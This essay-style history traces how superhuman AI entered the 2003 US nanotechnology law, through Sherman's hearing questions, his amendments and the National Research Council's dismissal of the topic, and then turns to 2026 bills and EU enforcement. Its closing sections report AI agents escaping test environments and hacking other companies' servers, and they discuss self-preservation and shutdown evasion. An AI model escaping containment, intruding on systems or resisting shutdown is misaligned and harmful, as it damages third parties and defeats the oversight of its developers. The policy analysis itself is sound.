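Brad Sherman, a Democrat from Los Angeles, said he had hours of questions but was given five minutes. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had produced the atomic bomb. He said that less than ten years had passed between Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about such a bomb and the first efforts to stop its spread. American troops were entering the centre of Baghdad that day, in a war the government had justified largely by Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. Sherman pointed out that the war was officially "a technology control project", and that it therefore made little sense to say that only fools would try to control science.

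He then asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's. He advised them to choose a number large enough that no one would hold them to it, because Congress would forget their answers within a decade.

| Witness | Answer | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 26 years | 2029 |
| Colvin | 45 years | 2048 |
| Winner | "I hope never" | None |
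| Peterson | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

Peterson added that she was surprised to hear the question there. Winner was the only witness who treated the event as a choice. He thought the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn that researchers were working towards a successor species, and asked why taxpayers should pay for it. Kurzweil answered that people would merge with their machines, so they would have no successor. He noted that some patients with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains.

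None of the three predicted dates has arrived, so it is too early to judge them. Kurzweil's and Peterson's dates would have seemed far too early to most AI researchers in 2003, but they no longer do. In *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech he updated in 2013, Sherman (2007) remembered the answers as a "consensus" of roughly 25 years, though only Kurzweil and Peterson had given figures near that.

### How superhuman AI got into the law

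The committee met again on 1 May to amend the bill. Sherman proposed that research on ethical concerns should include the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence", and the members agreed by voice vote. They also accepted his proposal for a study of whether nanotechnology needed safety standards. His list of subjects included self-copying machines, encryption, defensive technologies, "human brain extenders" and AI. Much of this list matches the safeguards in Kurzweil's written testimony. Kurzweil had taken many of those safeguards from the Foresight Institute, a small nanotechnology group in Palo Alto, whose ideas thus appear to have reached a federal bill within a month of his testimony.

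Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, wanted to reserve 5 per cent of the programme's funds for ethical and social research, but the committee voted this down. In The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), Sherman asked about an imaginary 900-pound creature with two brains and four hands, "Will we play soccer with it?" Such remarks were quotable, but they probably did not help him persuade colleagues who already considered the subject science fiction.

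The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 on 7 May (NIH, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*). In November, Senators George Allen and Ron Wyden, who had earlier helped write Section 230, put forward a version that negotiators from both chambers had already agreed on. President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December as Public Law 108-153, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003).

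| Proposal | In the committee's bill? | In the final law? |
|---|---|---|
| Consider superhuman intelligence (Sherman) | Yes, as "nonhuman intelligence" | Yes, as AI "which exceeds human capacity" |
| Study the need for safety standards, including for AI (Sherman) | Yes, within six years | Yes, with the first outside review |
| Study whether molecular manufacturing is possible (Peterson, then Wu) | Yes | Only for "molecular self-assembly" |
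| Citizens' panels (Winner, then Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas) | No | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| Reserve 5 per cent for research on social effects (Colvin, then Sherman and Bell) | No | No |

The AI wording is in Section 2(b)(10). It evidently comes from Sherman's amendment, though somebody replaced his "nonhuman intelligence" with a more exact phrase during the negotiations. The clause requires the nanotechnology programme to ensure that people consider the subject while they develop the technology, but it gives no official the power to stop, license or inspect anything.

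The final law gave Winner more than the committee's vote had suggested, because it names citizens' panels as one way to get the public's views. In March 2008 researchers funded by the National Science Foundation ran panels of this kind in six states, where about 75 people discussed using new technology to enhance human abilities. Peterson was less successful, because she had wanted a verdict on Eric Drexler's programmable machines and the law instead addressed self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, which was already ordinary chemistry.

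### "Premature and speculative at best"

Congress gave the safety study to the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The council's *Statement of Task* lists the use of nanotechnology in developing AI as one of six subjects for the reviewers to cover, but they declined to cover it. In the preface to *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council's report, they grouped AI with "similar topics popularized in science fiction" and wrote that assessing the need for standards would be "premature and speculative at best". They said they would deal with real risks instead of perceived ones, and by real risks they mainly meant those to health, safety and the environment.

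The 23 reviewers were not all hostile to grand ideas about the future; one of them, Peter Diamandis, later founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Their case was also reasonable, since in 2006 nobody knew how to build a superhuman AI and there was little to base a technical standard on. But Congress had asked whether standards were needed, and the reviewers could have answered "not yet" and listed developments that should prompt a new review. Hibbard had given roughly this answer in 2003, when he opposed regulating the AI of the day but proposed a threshold for later machines.

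The National Academies reviewed the programme several more times. In 2023 the president's science advisers recommended that Congress end or substantially revise the 2003 law, because nanotechnology had become an established field (PCAST, 2023). The law had tied superhuman AI to the wrong programme. The chips that run AI have nanoscale parts, but AI became powerful mainly because of software, data and much larger computers, which a nanotechnology office had no particular reason to watch.

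### Government action in 2026

Sherman kept returning to the subject. In his 2007 speech he distinguished intelligence from ambition, by which he meant a wish to survive and to change the world in order to survive. He said his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He had urged the Pentagon's research agency to design powerful computers without self-awareness, or at least without ambition.

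Congressman Brad Sherman's later bill has the same aim. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, describes grants and a research programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, self-preservation and self-chosen goals in AI systems. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The research would be useful, but self-awareness may be the wrong thing to look for. Even without self-awareness, a machine with an ordinary task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish the task.

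In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, reached the Internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* cites the incident as an example of dangerous behaviour by AI systems working on supposedly harmless, routine tasks.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to this and similar hacks with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow a government, or has dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown. The government could dissolve a company that tried to build superintelligence and imprison those in charge for up to 20 years. It would also have to seek similar bans abroad, which partly answers Vernor Vinge's objection that a ban only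 changes who builds superintelligence first. Enforcement is the harder problem, because nobody can test whether a system evades shutdown until somebody has built it. A limit on computing power would let inspectors act earlier.

Gizmodo considers the bill very unlikely to pass under the current administration. President Trump said in early November that he did not mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

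The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model that a company builds and tests but never sells.
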